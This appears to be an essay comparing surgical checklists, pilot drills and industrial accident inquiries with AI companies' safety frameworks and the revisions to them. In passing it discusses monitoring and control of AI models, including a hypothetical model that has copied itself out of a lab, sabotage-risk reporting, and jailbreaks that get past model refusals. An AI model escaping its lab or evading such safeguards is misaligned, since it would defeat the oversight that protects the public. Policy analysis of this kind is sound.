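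In the checklist's defense, Haynes and Gawande pointed to places that had introduced it with more help. Scotland supported its use for years, and surgical deaths there fell by 39%. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary program of coaching and team training had 22% fewer deaths, but the state as a whole showed no improvement. Critics say such studies just pick out hospitals that would have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande replied, "We do not disagree", adding only that motivated teams still need good tools.

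A checklist probably helps a team that wants to use it and has support, but requiring every hospital to report using one achieves much less. Ontario's 98% may well have been compliance on paper. AI companies that wrote frameworks because a summit called for them are more like Ontario's hospitals than the eight volunteer hospitals, and their own reports of compliance deserve about as much weight as Ontario's.

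In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape gave an example of serious support. Before Michigan hospitals could join a program to prevent catheter infections, their chief executives had to sign a letter promising to meet the team regularly and supervise its work. The hospitals then spent five months on training and data collection before they changed anything. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within a year and a half. Leape argued more broadly that using a checklist means the surgeon, the most powerful person in the room, has to let everyone else share responsibility for safety, and that a ministry can't bring this about by requiring a form.

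### Checklists for the moment of crisis

The WHO checklist is for routine surgery, but a safety framework also has to work in an emergency, when people are frightened and short of time. A different kind of checklist is meant for emergencies. Operating-room crises such as a stopped heart or massive bleeding are common across a big hospital but rare for any one doctor, and teams normally handle them from memory.

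Arriaga, Bader and Wong (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. Each team used a set of checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory for the other half. Becker's ASC, a trade publication for surgery centers, reports that teams missed 23% of the critical steps from memory and 6% with the checklists. Differences in skill between teams can't explain this gap, because the same people worked under both conditions. Afterward, 97% of the participants wanted their own surgeons to use the checklists in such a crisis.

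This is strong evidence that good instructions help people under pressure, and it counts against a simple reading of the "work as done" school, which expects skilled staff to do best by adapting. But the researchers had already solved several problems that a real hospital has to solve. The checklists were up to date, within reach and matched to the crisis, and everyone had come to the simulator expecting an emergency. The researchers also measured completed steps rather than survival, because the patients were simulated.

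The disagreement about checklists is less puzzling because Arriaga and colleagues measured what a checklist does when people use it, while the Ontario study measured what happens after an authority orders people to use one. An AI company needs procedures that work and staff who use them, since even an excellent procedure for cutting off access to a stolen model won't help if the engineer on duty has never opened it.

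### Emergencies that pilots knew were coming

Practice should help with that, and airlines practice more than almost anyone. Regulators require pilots to show in a simulator that they can handle engine failures, stalls and sudden changes of wind near the ground. But pilots know which emergencies they will face in these tests and roughly when each one will start.

For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them the same kinds of emergency in two ways, first as the pilots knew them from training and then without the usual cues. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar versions. When the emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The researchers concluded that standard training may produce memorized routines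 that work mainly in the training situation.

The pilots' training lacked drill realism, which is how closely an exercise reproduces the surprise, ambiguity, time pressure and consequences of a real emergency. They could demonstrate the skills on request, but they had not practiced recognizing an emergency, because in training they always knew one was coming. The sample was small, with eighteen pilots in one type of simulator. The results probably overstate how well the pilots would do in a real emergency, because people in a simulator experiment expect something to happen.

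In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether unpredictable practice helps pilots handle surprises. Twenty pilots learned to deal with control problems in an aircraft most of them didn't know. Ten practiced in a fixed, predictable way, and the other ten faced the problems in varied forms without knowing what would come next. All twenty then met a surprise that required the same knowledge in a new situation, and the pilots with the unpredictable training did better.

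Each group had ten people, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, and a test soon after training can't show whether the benefit lasts for years. But the two studies support the same conclusion. A company that passes a scheduled drill has shown that its staff know the procedure, which is useful to know, but its performance in the drill probably overstates how well it would respond to an unexpected alarm that might be a bug.

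### A rehearsal for a pandemic

A drill can also be realistic and reveal the right problems, yet change little. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, which ended with a four-day simulated response in August. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of influenza home from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. Planners assumed that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, twelve states and dozens of hospitals took part.

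During the exercise, officials were unsure which federal agency was in charge and what powers the government had to order production of supplies. States didn't know how to request equipment, and there were not enough masks and ventilators to send them. Cities and states made conflicting decisions about closing schools. The department described these problems in a draft report in October 2019. The public learned of the report from *The New York Times* the following March, when COVID-19 was already spreading across the country.

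By then, much of what the exercise had simulated was happening. States were bidding against one another for masks and ventilators. The health department led the federal response until the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over in March 2020.

It would be unfair to blame officials for every shortage, because the virus appeared about two months after the draft report, which was too little time to build mask factories. Deciding who was in charge would have been much easier, but the government hadn't done that either. The exercise was limited, too, because it was about influenza, which laboratories already knew how to test for. It gave officials little practice for what happened in February 2020, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits for the new coronavirus.

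One case can't show how the response would have gone without the exercise, and some participants may have done better because they had practiced. But the example suggests asking whether anyone at a company that runs drills has the money, authority and deadline to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

### What surgeons and pilots can't show

In all the simulator trials, experts already agreed on the right response. When a patient's heart stops, doctors know which steps to take, so the researchers only had to count how many the team remembered. A lab facing a capability surprise may have no such list. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out a Critical level in Astra, it had no earlier case to learn the correct response from. A checklist can help a lab with the parts of an emergency that repeat, such as cutting off access, changing passwords, saving the logs and reaching the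 right people at night. It helps much less in deciding whether an ambiguous test result is an emergency.

The larger gap is that neither the surgeons nor the pilots in these simulators gave up anything valuable by doing the right thing. Real pilots also risk dying in a crash, as Leape points out, while patients bear nearly all the consequences of a surgical mistake. AI labs are more like hospitals in this respect because outsiders would suffer most of the harm. The simulator trials are therefore good evidence about execution, and to some extent about detection, but almost no evidence about whether an executive will halt a profitable launch.

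The time scale also differs. A surgical crisis lasts minutes, too short for anyone to rewrite the rules, but a lab may have weeks between a worrying test and a release date. Managers can use those weeks to collect better evidence or to find reasons to drop the rule. No trial of crisis checklists has tested that kind of pressure. The theories of costly promises and normalization address it, but the evidence for them comes from case histories and models, not experiments.

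Two results should still carry over to AI labs, because they depend more on how people behave than on the specifics of medicine or aviation. Organizations overstate how faithfully they follow their own procedures, and people perform better in an emergency they expect. AI labs would need unusual evidence to show they are exceptions, and in some ways they are worse placed, because their staff face serious emergencies less often and their systems change faster.

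### What AI companies promised to practice

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, made the company's Safety Advisory Group responsible for calling for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and help the company work out default responses in advance. OpenAI also wanted them to test how its procedures would stand up to "the pressures of our business or our culture".

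Few companies have stated so clearly in writing that their own commercial interests could defeat their safety rules and that they should test for this. None of the surgical or aviation trials tested for it. OpenAI made a similar public promise when it announced the framework, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also wanted several groups within the company to have a "big red button" that would halt things immediately in an emergency. A drill would be a good way to learn whether anyone would be willing to press it.

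A weakness of the promise was that OpenAI's leadership would decide about both drills and releases. The people whose behavior under business pressure most needed testing could therefore decide whether to hold the test and what it involved.

Sixteen months later, in version 2 of the framework (April 2025), OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes. It explained that it was shifting to "a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming" its safeguards and assessing how well they work. Red-teaming means having people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Version 2 does not require drills. Neither version reports the result of one, so the frameworks don't show whether OpenAI ever carried out the annual exercise it had recommended.

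There is a reasonable case for the change. An annual drill on a date everyone knows could become the sort of routine that Casner and his colleagues found in pilots. Continuous attacks produce far more data, and they can come at inconvenient times. The examples in version 2 are sensible, too. Testers could see how many accounts a banned user can create without being caught, or how long the company takes to fix a new way around a model's refusals. Another example, which comes close to a drill, is a study showing that staff understand a monitor's warning and act on it before serious harm occurs.

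But red-teaming and drills test different things. A red team can discover that a filter fails in 3% of attacks, but not whether the chief executive would delay a launch because of it, or whether the advisory group could meet on a Saturday night. OpenAI kept its "fast track", which allows the advisory group to review a report urgently when a risk develops quickly. Practical drift would most affect rarely used procedures like this one, and dropping the drills removed the obvious way to find out whether it still works. The breach at Hugging Face later tested OpenAI's emergency arrangements in practice.

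Anthropic made a more specific promise in the October 2024 version of its policy. It would develop procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, for responding to a security incident involving model weights, and for dealing with severe vulnerabilities in a released model, including by restricting access. It would then run exercises to make sure it was ready. The scenarios are well chosen, especially the first, because a training pause is costly even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. However, the policy set no schedule for the exercises and didn't commit Anthropic to publishing what it learned.

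These documents show what two leading companies intended to practice, but they give no times, failures or corrections from a completed drill. The companies may still have held drills, since they may have good security reasons to keep a detailed account private. But publishing a few figures would reveal little. Hospitals in Ontario had to publish a number, although it was the wrong one.

### What a convincing drill would involve

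A drill could test OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training after an alarm. A tester could plant realistic evidence of a breach without warning the people on duty and time how long they take to pause. The drill would be most useful when a pause would be most disruptive, such as in the last week before a launch. Someone outside the research team would have to choose the moment, so that the team doesn't know when its own test is coming.

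Such a drill would be expensive because a real pause wastes computing time, and too many planted alarms might teach staff to assume every alarm is a test. A company could limit both problems by stopping the exercise as soon as staff give the order to pause. This would test the decision, but the company would still need to check separately that the order works.

Annual drills would also take a long time to show that a team is reliable. A team that fails 63% of the time would still pass three in a row about once in 20 tries (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.05), so three passes can't rule out a team that bad with much confidence. After ten passes in a row, the corresponding failure rate is 26%, still far too high for a last line of defense. Drills are better at exposing weaknesses than at showing that none remain, and one genuine failure, described in enough detail to fix, would probably be more useful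 than several years of passes.

Exercises that involve several organizations have mostly helped governments prepare for security incidents rather than tested whether a lab would obey its own framework. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through their response to an AI security incident. OpenAI was among the companies that took part. The agency used the discussions to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about such incidents. The playbook gives advice but doesn't assess how any company performed. In Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organization RAND published in 2025, participants played senior US officials facing cyberattacks of uncertain origin.

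Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the frameworks encourage this neglect because they concentrate on preventing disasters and leave the response to be improvised. Companies, cloud providers and governments would discuss some of the hardest questions for the first time during a crisis. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that has copied itself out of a lab but failed to improve itself. Nobody would be sure how dangerous this was, and the frameworks have no clear procedure for it.

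Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each organization would file what it would do in specified scenarios, what would trigger the action and what resources it would commit. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, which would be updated using the results of drills and real incidents. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. The bond would address Kydland and Prescott's problem by making the promise more expensive to break when breaking it is most tempting.

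The proposal is untested, and a registry could easily fill with fantasy documents like Alyeska's oil spill plan. Mengesha also expects companies to resist precise triggers, because vagueness leaves them room to maneuver against rivals and regulators. The independent panel may be the most valuable part of the proposal. If it also ran the drills, it could keep the date and details of the next one secret from the company, so staff would have to recognize the emergency for themselves.

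## Accident inquiries in other industries

Unlike the simulator trials, official inquiries into disasters cover decisions by people who stood to lose something by stopping. Investigators can question everyone involved and read internal messages, so they can sometimes reconstruct a decision hour by hour.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Before each shuttle launch, NASA required contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly, and managers at successively higher levels reviewed the certificates. In July 1985, after damage to a backup seal showed that the main one had failed, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the booster rockets. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's flight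 did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F. Cold hardens the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On the coldest earlier flight, at 53°F, a lot of soot had blown past them. In a conference call that evening, about twelve hours before the scheduled launch, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

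NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation against launching. One said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights under the old rules, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's team left the call for a planned five-minute discussion that lasted thirty minutes. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

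The failure was at the decision step. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Lund's explanation is more instructive. He was used to proving to NASA that the boosters were ready, but that night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could, and with the burden of proof shifted, gaps in the data counted in favor of launching.

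NASA followed its review process for this flight, so following it more strictly would not have helped. The weakness was that lower-level managers decided what was worth reporting. Mulloy thought the seals should be handled at his own level. His project didn't classify seal erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports that could have alerted anyone above it. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections.

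### A deferred inspection at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of certain reactors, including one at Davis-Besse in Ohio. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for an inspection by December 31. The owner, FirstEnergy, replied that it could run safely until it stopped to refuel at the end of March. Around the start of December, the NRC shelved the order and accepted February 16, 2002. This date looks more like a compromise than a technical judgment about the cracks, because it was 47 days after the NRC's deadline and 43 days before the end of March.

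On March 7, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin steel lining still held in the coolant at that spot. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, called the cavity the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

The agency's inspector general blamed the NRC's delay in closing the plant largely on staff concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, as reported in ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Chairman Meserve (2003) replied for the whole commission that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". According to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), NRC staff had considered only the risk from cracked nozzles and said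 they would have closed the plant at once if they had known about the hole.

That is a fair defense of the staff's reasoning in late 2001, but it places the failure earlier. GAO reproduced a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's own inspector at the plant could have seen during the refueling stop in 2000. So detection failed first, over years, and deferring the inspection then left the damage in place for another seven weeks. Those weeks probably added little to the corrosion, but nobody knew that when the NRC granted the delay.

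### Macondo's pressure test and spill plan

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well was plugged with cement until another rig could come to produce the oil. It was nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the final report of the national commission on the spill. The main remaining check on the cement was a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to zero and checks whether it stays there, as it should if the cement is sound.

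During a negative pressure test on the Macondo well, pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, while a second line into the same well showed no flow. The men on the rig concluded that heavy fluid higher up was causing the reading, an explanation the national commission's experts later rejected. BP's lawyers told Congress that company officials decided at 8:00 p.m. that the results justified going on, according to emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010). The well blew out less than two hours later. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

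Detection failed here even though the gauge worked. It is hard to call this a breach of procedure because so little procedure existed. Neither BP nor the rig's owner, Transocean, had internal instructions for running or interpreting the test, and the regulator didn't require it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. BP also had no enforced rule that staff must call the shore office about confusing data. *Negative Test Protocols*, a collection of documents from the US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, shows that BP revised its plans for the test from April 12 until the day of the blowout. Transocean let any worker on the rig stop work, but workers would use that authority only if they saw a reason to.

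The second written control, BP's spill response plan for the Gulf, failed at the execution step. It listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there, and named a wildlife expert who had died years before BP filed it. Much like Alyeska's plan for Alaska, it was a control only on paper. BP had no proven way to cap a well a mile underwater, and engineers had to invent one during the 87 days that oil flowed. *Stopping the Spill*, a paper by the national commission's staff, calls the whole operation "unprecedented."

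### The plan that Switzerland set aside

After the 2008 financial crisis, Switzerland and other countries required their largest banks to prepare for their own failure, so that shareholders and bondholders would bear the losses rather than taxpayers. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, wrote a resolution plan for restructuring or winding up each large Swiss bank. Credit Suisse "earned full marks" for its part of this work just months before it collapsed, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

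In October 2022 customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs from Credit Suisse within weeks. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, then drafted the legal orders for a restructuring, and in November it rehearsed valuing the bank, using real figures, with about 70 people from foreign authorities. The next run on the bank began on March 15, 2023. FINMA had assumed it would have two to four weeks between seeing a collapse coming and having to act, but it had a few days.

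Under the plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, replaced the chairman, and converted bonds into new shares, raising the bank's capital by about 73 billion francs. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) recounts that the papers were ready to sign on Sunday, March 19. That day, the government instead announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The state and the central bank made 257 billion francs available in loans and guarantees to support the deal.

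The sources differ on whether the plan was usable. FINMA says it was a valid alternative and that the authorities chose the merger because it was quicker and less risky. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, agrees in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that the plan was "executable" and reports that foreign regulators were ready to support it. But FINMA wrote the plan and the Board wrote the standard behind it, so both had a reason to find that their work had held up. In *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), the Expert Group on Banking Stability, which the Swiss finance ministry appointed, called it an "open question" whether the plan could have worked.

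The most detailed account is the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), based on 79 hearings. It finds that the authorities had fully developed three options: the takeover, the restructuring and temporary state ownership. FINMA says it would have ordered the restructuring if the banks hadn't reached a deal that Sunday. The committee couldn't establish what the authorities would have done without a deal, and thought they had not yet agreed on a Plan B.

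The plan also lacked an essential part, a state-guaranteed loan known as a public liquidity backstop. The bank needed one because it was running out of cash, and converting bonds into shares would have given it only capital. The Financial Stability Board had recommended a backstop in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank wanted it by 2018, but the Swiss government didn't settle the outlines of a bill until 2022. In November 2022 officials considered introducing it by emergency decree but held off, partly because Credit Suisse feared that the announcement would frighten the markets. They used emergency powers during the March crisis.

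The plan was probably ready as a set of legal documents but unproven as a way to stop a run, since nobody had ever restructured a bank of that size in this way. Of the four steps, persistence was the one that failed. At the first serious test, the government dropped the principle that owners and bondholders should bear losses before the public took on any risk. It may still have made the right choice. The merger calmed the markets, and UBS gave up the government guarantees that August without the state having lost money. The plan was also of some use in the negotiations. That Sunday morning, officials told Credit Suisse's chairman that the bank would have to be liquidated if the deal fell through, and such a threat is more believable when the legal documents are already prepared.

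### Improvisation at Fukushima Daini

The tsunami of March 11, 2011, caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. It also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about seven miles to the south. Three of its reactors lost the pumps that carried their heat to the sea. The written emergency procedures covered how to keep water flowing into the reactors in the meantime, but not how to rebuild a cooling system amid wreckage and aftershocks.

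The site's superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, decided to bring in replacement motors and run temporary power cables to the surviving pumps. *How the Other Fukushima Plant Survived* (Ranjay Gulati, Charles Casto and Charlotte Krontiris, 2014) describes how some 200 workers laid more than five miles of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day, a job that would normally take weeks with machinery. Masuda first gave priority to one reactor, then had the cable rerouted when his engineers saw pressure rising faster in another. Workers restored cooling to the most endangered reactor early on March 14, and all four reactors were safely shut down the next day.

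An auditor who scored how closely staff followed written instructions would have missed the most important work at Daini and given NASA's launch reviews good marks. Daini's success depended on preparation as well as improvisation. The operators kept the reactors covered with water using a backup method that the company had prepared years earlier for severe accidents. The Japanese government's investigation committee, in its final report of 2012, praised them for checking that the next source of water worked before giving up the current one. At one of the Daiichi reactors, operators had shut off an emergency pump without making sure of its replacement.

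Daini was also lucky. One outside power line survived, whereas Daiichi lost almost all its electricity. Many workers were on site because the earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon. BP's engineers also improvised with great skill, but they took 87 days to stop the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Asking whether a departure from the plan added or removed protection, given what people knew at the time, is a better test than asking whether they obeyed the plan. Masuda's staff did more than the procedures required, at some risk to themselves. The NRC accepted less than its own staff had called for, which benefited the company it regulated. The test doesn't depend on the outcome, so the deferral at Davis-Besse would count against the NRC even if workers had opened the reactor and found only minor cracks. It doesn't settle every case. The Swiss government gave up one kind of protection to get another,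 and people can reasonably disagree about whether that was a good exchange.

### What inquiries leave out

Four of these five cases are famous because something went badly wrong, and the fifth because it nearly did. They therefore have the same weakness as the case studies of drift, which leave out warnings that weren't followed by an accident or near miss.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 launches end in disaster, and managers had overruled an engineer's objection before 9 of those 10. If managers overruled engineers before 400 launches in all, the chance of disaster is 2.25% for those launches (9 in 400) and about 0.17% for the rest (1 in 600), so an overruled objection is a strong warning sign. If they overruled engineers before 900 launches, the chance is 1% in both groups (9 in 900 and 1 in 100), and an overruled objection doesn't help predict disaster. An inquiry that studies only the 10 disasters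 can't distinguish these cases, because it would find 9 overruled objections in both.

The people arguing about Challenger made a version of this mistake. They compared only the flights with damaged seals, and because one of those had taken off at 75°F, temperature didn't seem to matter much. Most of the evidence Lund needed that night was in the flights without damage, which the presidential commission later included. The seals had suffered heat damage on all 4 flights with the joints at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer flights.

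Knowing the outcome also distorts judgment. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had read how it ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to ignore what they knew. Investigators always know the outcome, and Vaughan's discovery that the Challenger waivers had followed NASA's rules, in the passage that Aerossurance quotes, shows what they can get wrong as a result. The inspector general at Davis-Besse also wrote after the cavity had been discovered, which made a seven-week delay look much worse than it had in December 2001.

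Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae applied this kind of criticism to safety audits in *How Audits Fail According to Accident Investigations* (2024). They examined the "if only" reasoning in reports on major accidents, where investigators name an audit that missed the hazard and infer that a better one would have caught it. The inference may be correct, but accident reports can't establish it, because they don't include audits that prevented accidents. Earlier, in *Writing Plans Instead of Eliminating Risks* (2022), they argued that safety documents can make work less safe when people assume that having a plan means they have dealt with the danger.

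*Audit Masquerade* (2024), by Hutchinson and his colleagues, examined corrective actions from ordinary safety audits rather than starting from a disaster, so the objection about selection doesn't apply to it. Most of the actions fixed paperwork and left the physical hazards alone. That makes it more likely that Credit Suisse's full marks reflected what such assessments typically measure.

Given these weaknesses, the five cases can't show how often safety rules fail under pressure, or that any one change would have prevented a disaster. They are better evidence of how a rule can fail, particularly where participants describe their own reasoning, as Lund did, or where drafts and messages survive from before the outcome.

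### Which lessons apply to AI labs

A lab could easily reverse the burden of proof, as Thiokol did, because dangerous-capability tests are often ambiguous and the people who want to launch can always ask for firmer proof of danger. OpenAI's 30-minute rule guards against this during training by making a pause the default, but most release decisions have no such rule. Labs also share NASA's problem with classification. If a team decides that a strange result doesn't bear on a threshold, the people with authority to stop a launch may never hear of it.

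Credit Suisse feared alarming the markets, and AI companies face a similar problem. Pausing a model shows customers and investors that something is wrong, so a company has a reason to wait until the danger is undeniable. A lab's emergency plan may also depend on a cloud provider or a government, just as FINMA's plan depended on a loan that only the state could guarantee.

Other features of these cases don't carry over to AI labs. Engineers already knew that boric acid corrodes steel and that gas rises in a well, and bank runs are centuries old. At Davis-Besse and Macondo, people failed to recognize a familiar danger, whereas a lab may face one that nobody has seen before. These industries also had established regulators. The NRC had an inspector stationed at Davis-Besse and the legal power to close the plant. FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and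 recorded 382 points that needed action. AI labs have had no comparable regulator for most of their existence. But a strong regulator doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the NRC bargained over its own deadline.

AI labs have an advantage over all of these organizations because they can keep complete logs and run the same model again under the same conditions, whereas NASA couldn't fly the same launch twice. Labs could also collect data that accident inquiries almost never have, by recording every time someone overrides a warning, even when no harm results.

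## How the written commitments have changed

Labs rarely publish records of overridden warnings, but Anthropic publishes a dated log of changes to its framework, usually with reasons. Anyone can therefore check how close an old rule was to making the company give something up when the company changed it. Anthropic's framework is the oldest, and it went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

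### The first revisions

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy in October 2024, it listed four lapses. It responded to one by starting to track gaps in its testing methods, and to the other three by changing or clarifying the rule. For instance, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. After failing to design one set of tests around the safety margin its policy called for, it replaced that fixed margin with a looser requirement.

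Anthropic gave believable reasons. Quarterly testing had kept teams running tests when they could have been improving them, and nobody could say how large the margin should be. Still, procedural drift can become official policy this way, when a company departs from a rule in practice and then rewrites the rule to match.

Two changes in the spring of 2025 came closer to affecting a real constraint. At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On March 31, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. About seven weeks later, in May, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It could therefore release its first ASL-3 model without having settled how to recognize one that needed ASL-4. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider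 all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

On May 14, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded every insider working for a state, and sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the model's refusals) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

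The argument has some merit, but the number of possible thieves is a poor measure of the damage one of them could do, because a company can't recall stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic also cited no new evidence about insiders. Under the old wording, it would have needed defenses against them before claiming to meet the standard, and the log doesn't show whether it had those defenses.

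### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Anthropic won't train or deploy a model unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
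| Duty at that threshold | A written case that Anthropic has found and reduced the main risks of misalignment | Projects on security, record-keeping and alignment, and a Risk Report with outside review |
| Theft of weights by states | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Less careful rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts with lower safeguards and raises them in certain situations |

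Critics have focused on the first row. Anthropic had publicly promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place, which implied that the company would have to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has called the move away from this implied promise the biggest change in that version.

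However, the old promise was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces an exception that Anthropic kept in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, 16 months before dropping the promise itself, Anthropic made the exception much wider. The company could now lower its safeguards if any rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government to act. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

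The change to the AI research threshold is more troubling because of its timing. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only the next one up. If the old threshold had stayed, Anthropic would probably soon have had to declare it crossed, or deny it on even weaker evidence. Of all the changes in the log, this one is most like the change made by the imaginary company Calder.

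The change looks better given that Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks, although the rule didn't require one. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and Anthropic promised to report on their capabilities and on how it monitors them. But Anthropic's duty has changed from explaining how it had dealt with the risks to describing them.

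### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. One goal was to build an internal system that could get past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. An earlier goal was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which it did by April. Because Anthropic both sets the goals and grades the results, an early finish could reflect either good work or an easy target.

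Anthropic must meet stricter requirements in its Risk Reports. It must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and explain why it is going ahead. If its reasons depend partly on those competitors, it must set out what it knows about their safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic could therefore publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Under version 2.2, publishing such a report would have meant admitting that it had broken its commitments, unless it invoked the exception.

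An appendix on competitors contains the two duties to delay, one for when Anthropic is clearly ahead and one for when every leading rival has strong safeguards. The first duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when the pressure to release would be growing. If a rival has adopted a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily a delay.

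Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model had crossed the AI research threshold and the public report left out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February Risk Report and found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that a promise to pause wouldn't have exposed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since.

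These early reviews lacked some of the protections that Anthropic promises for compulsory ones, in which reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto their review of the August report. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted anything.

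### Four more versions by July

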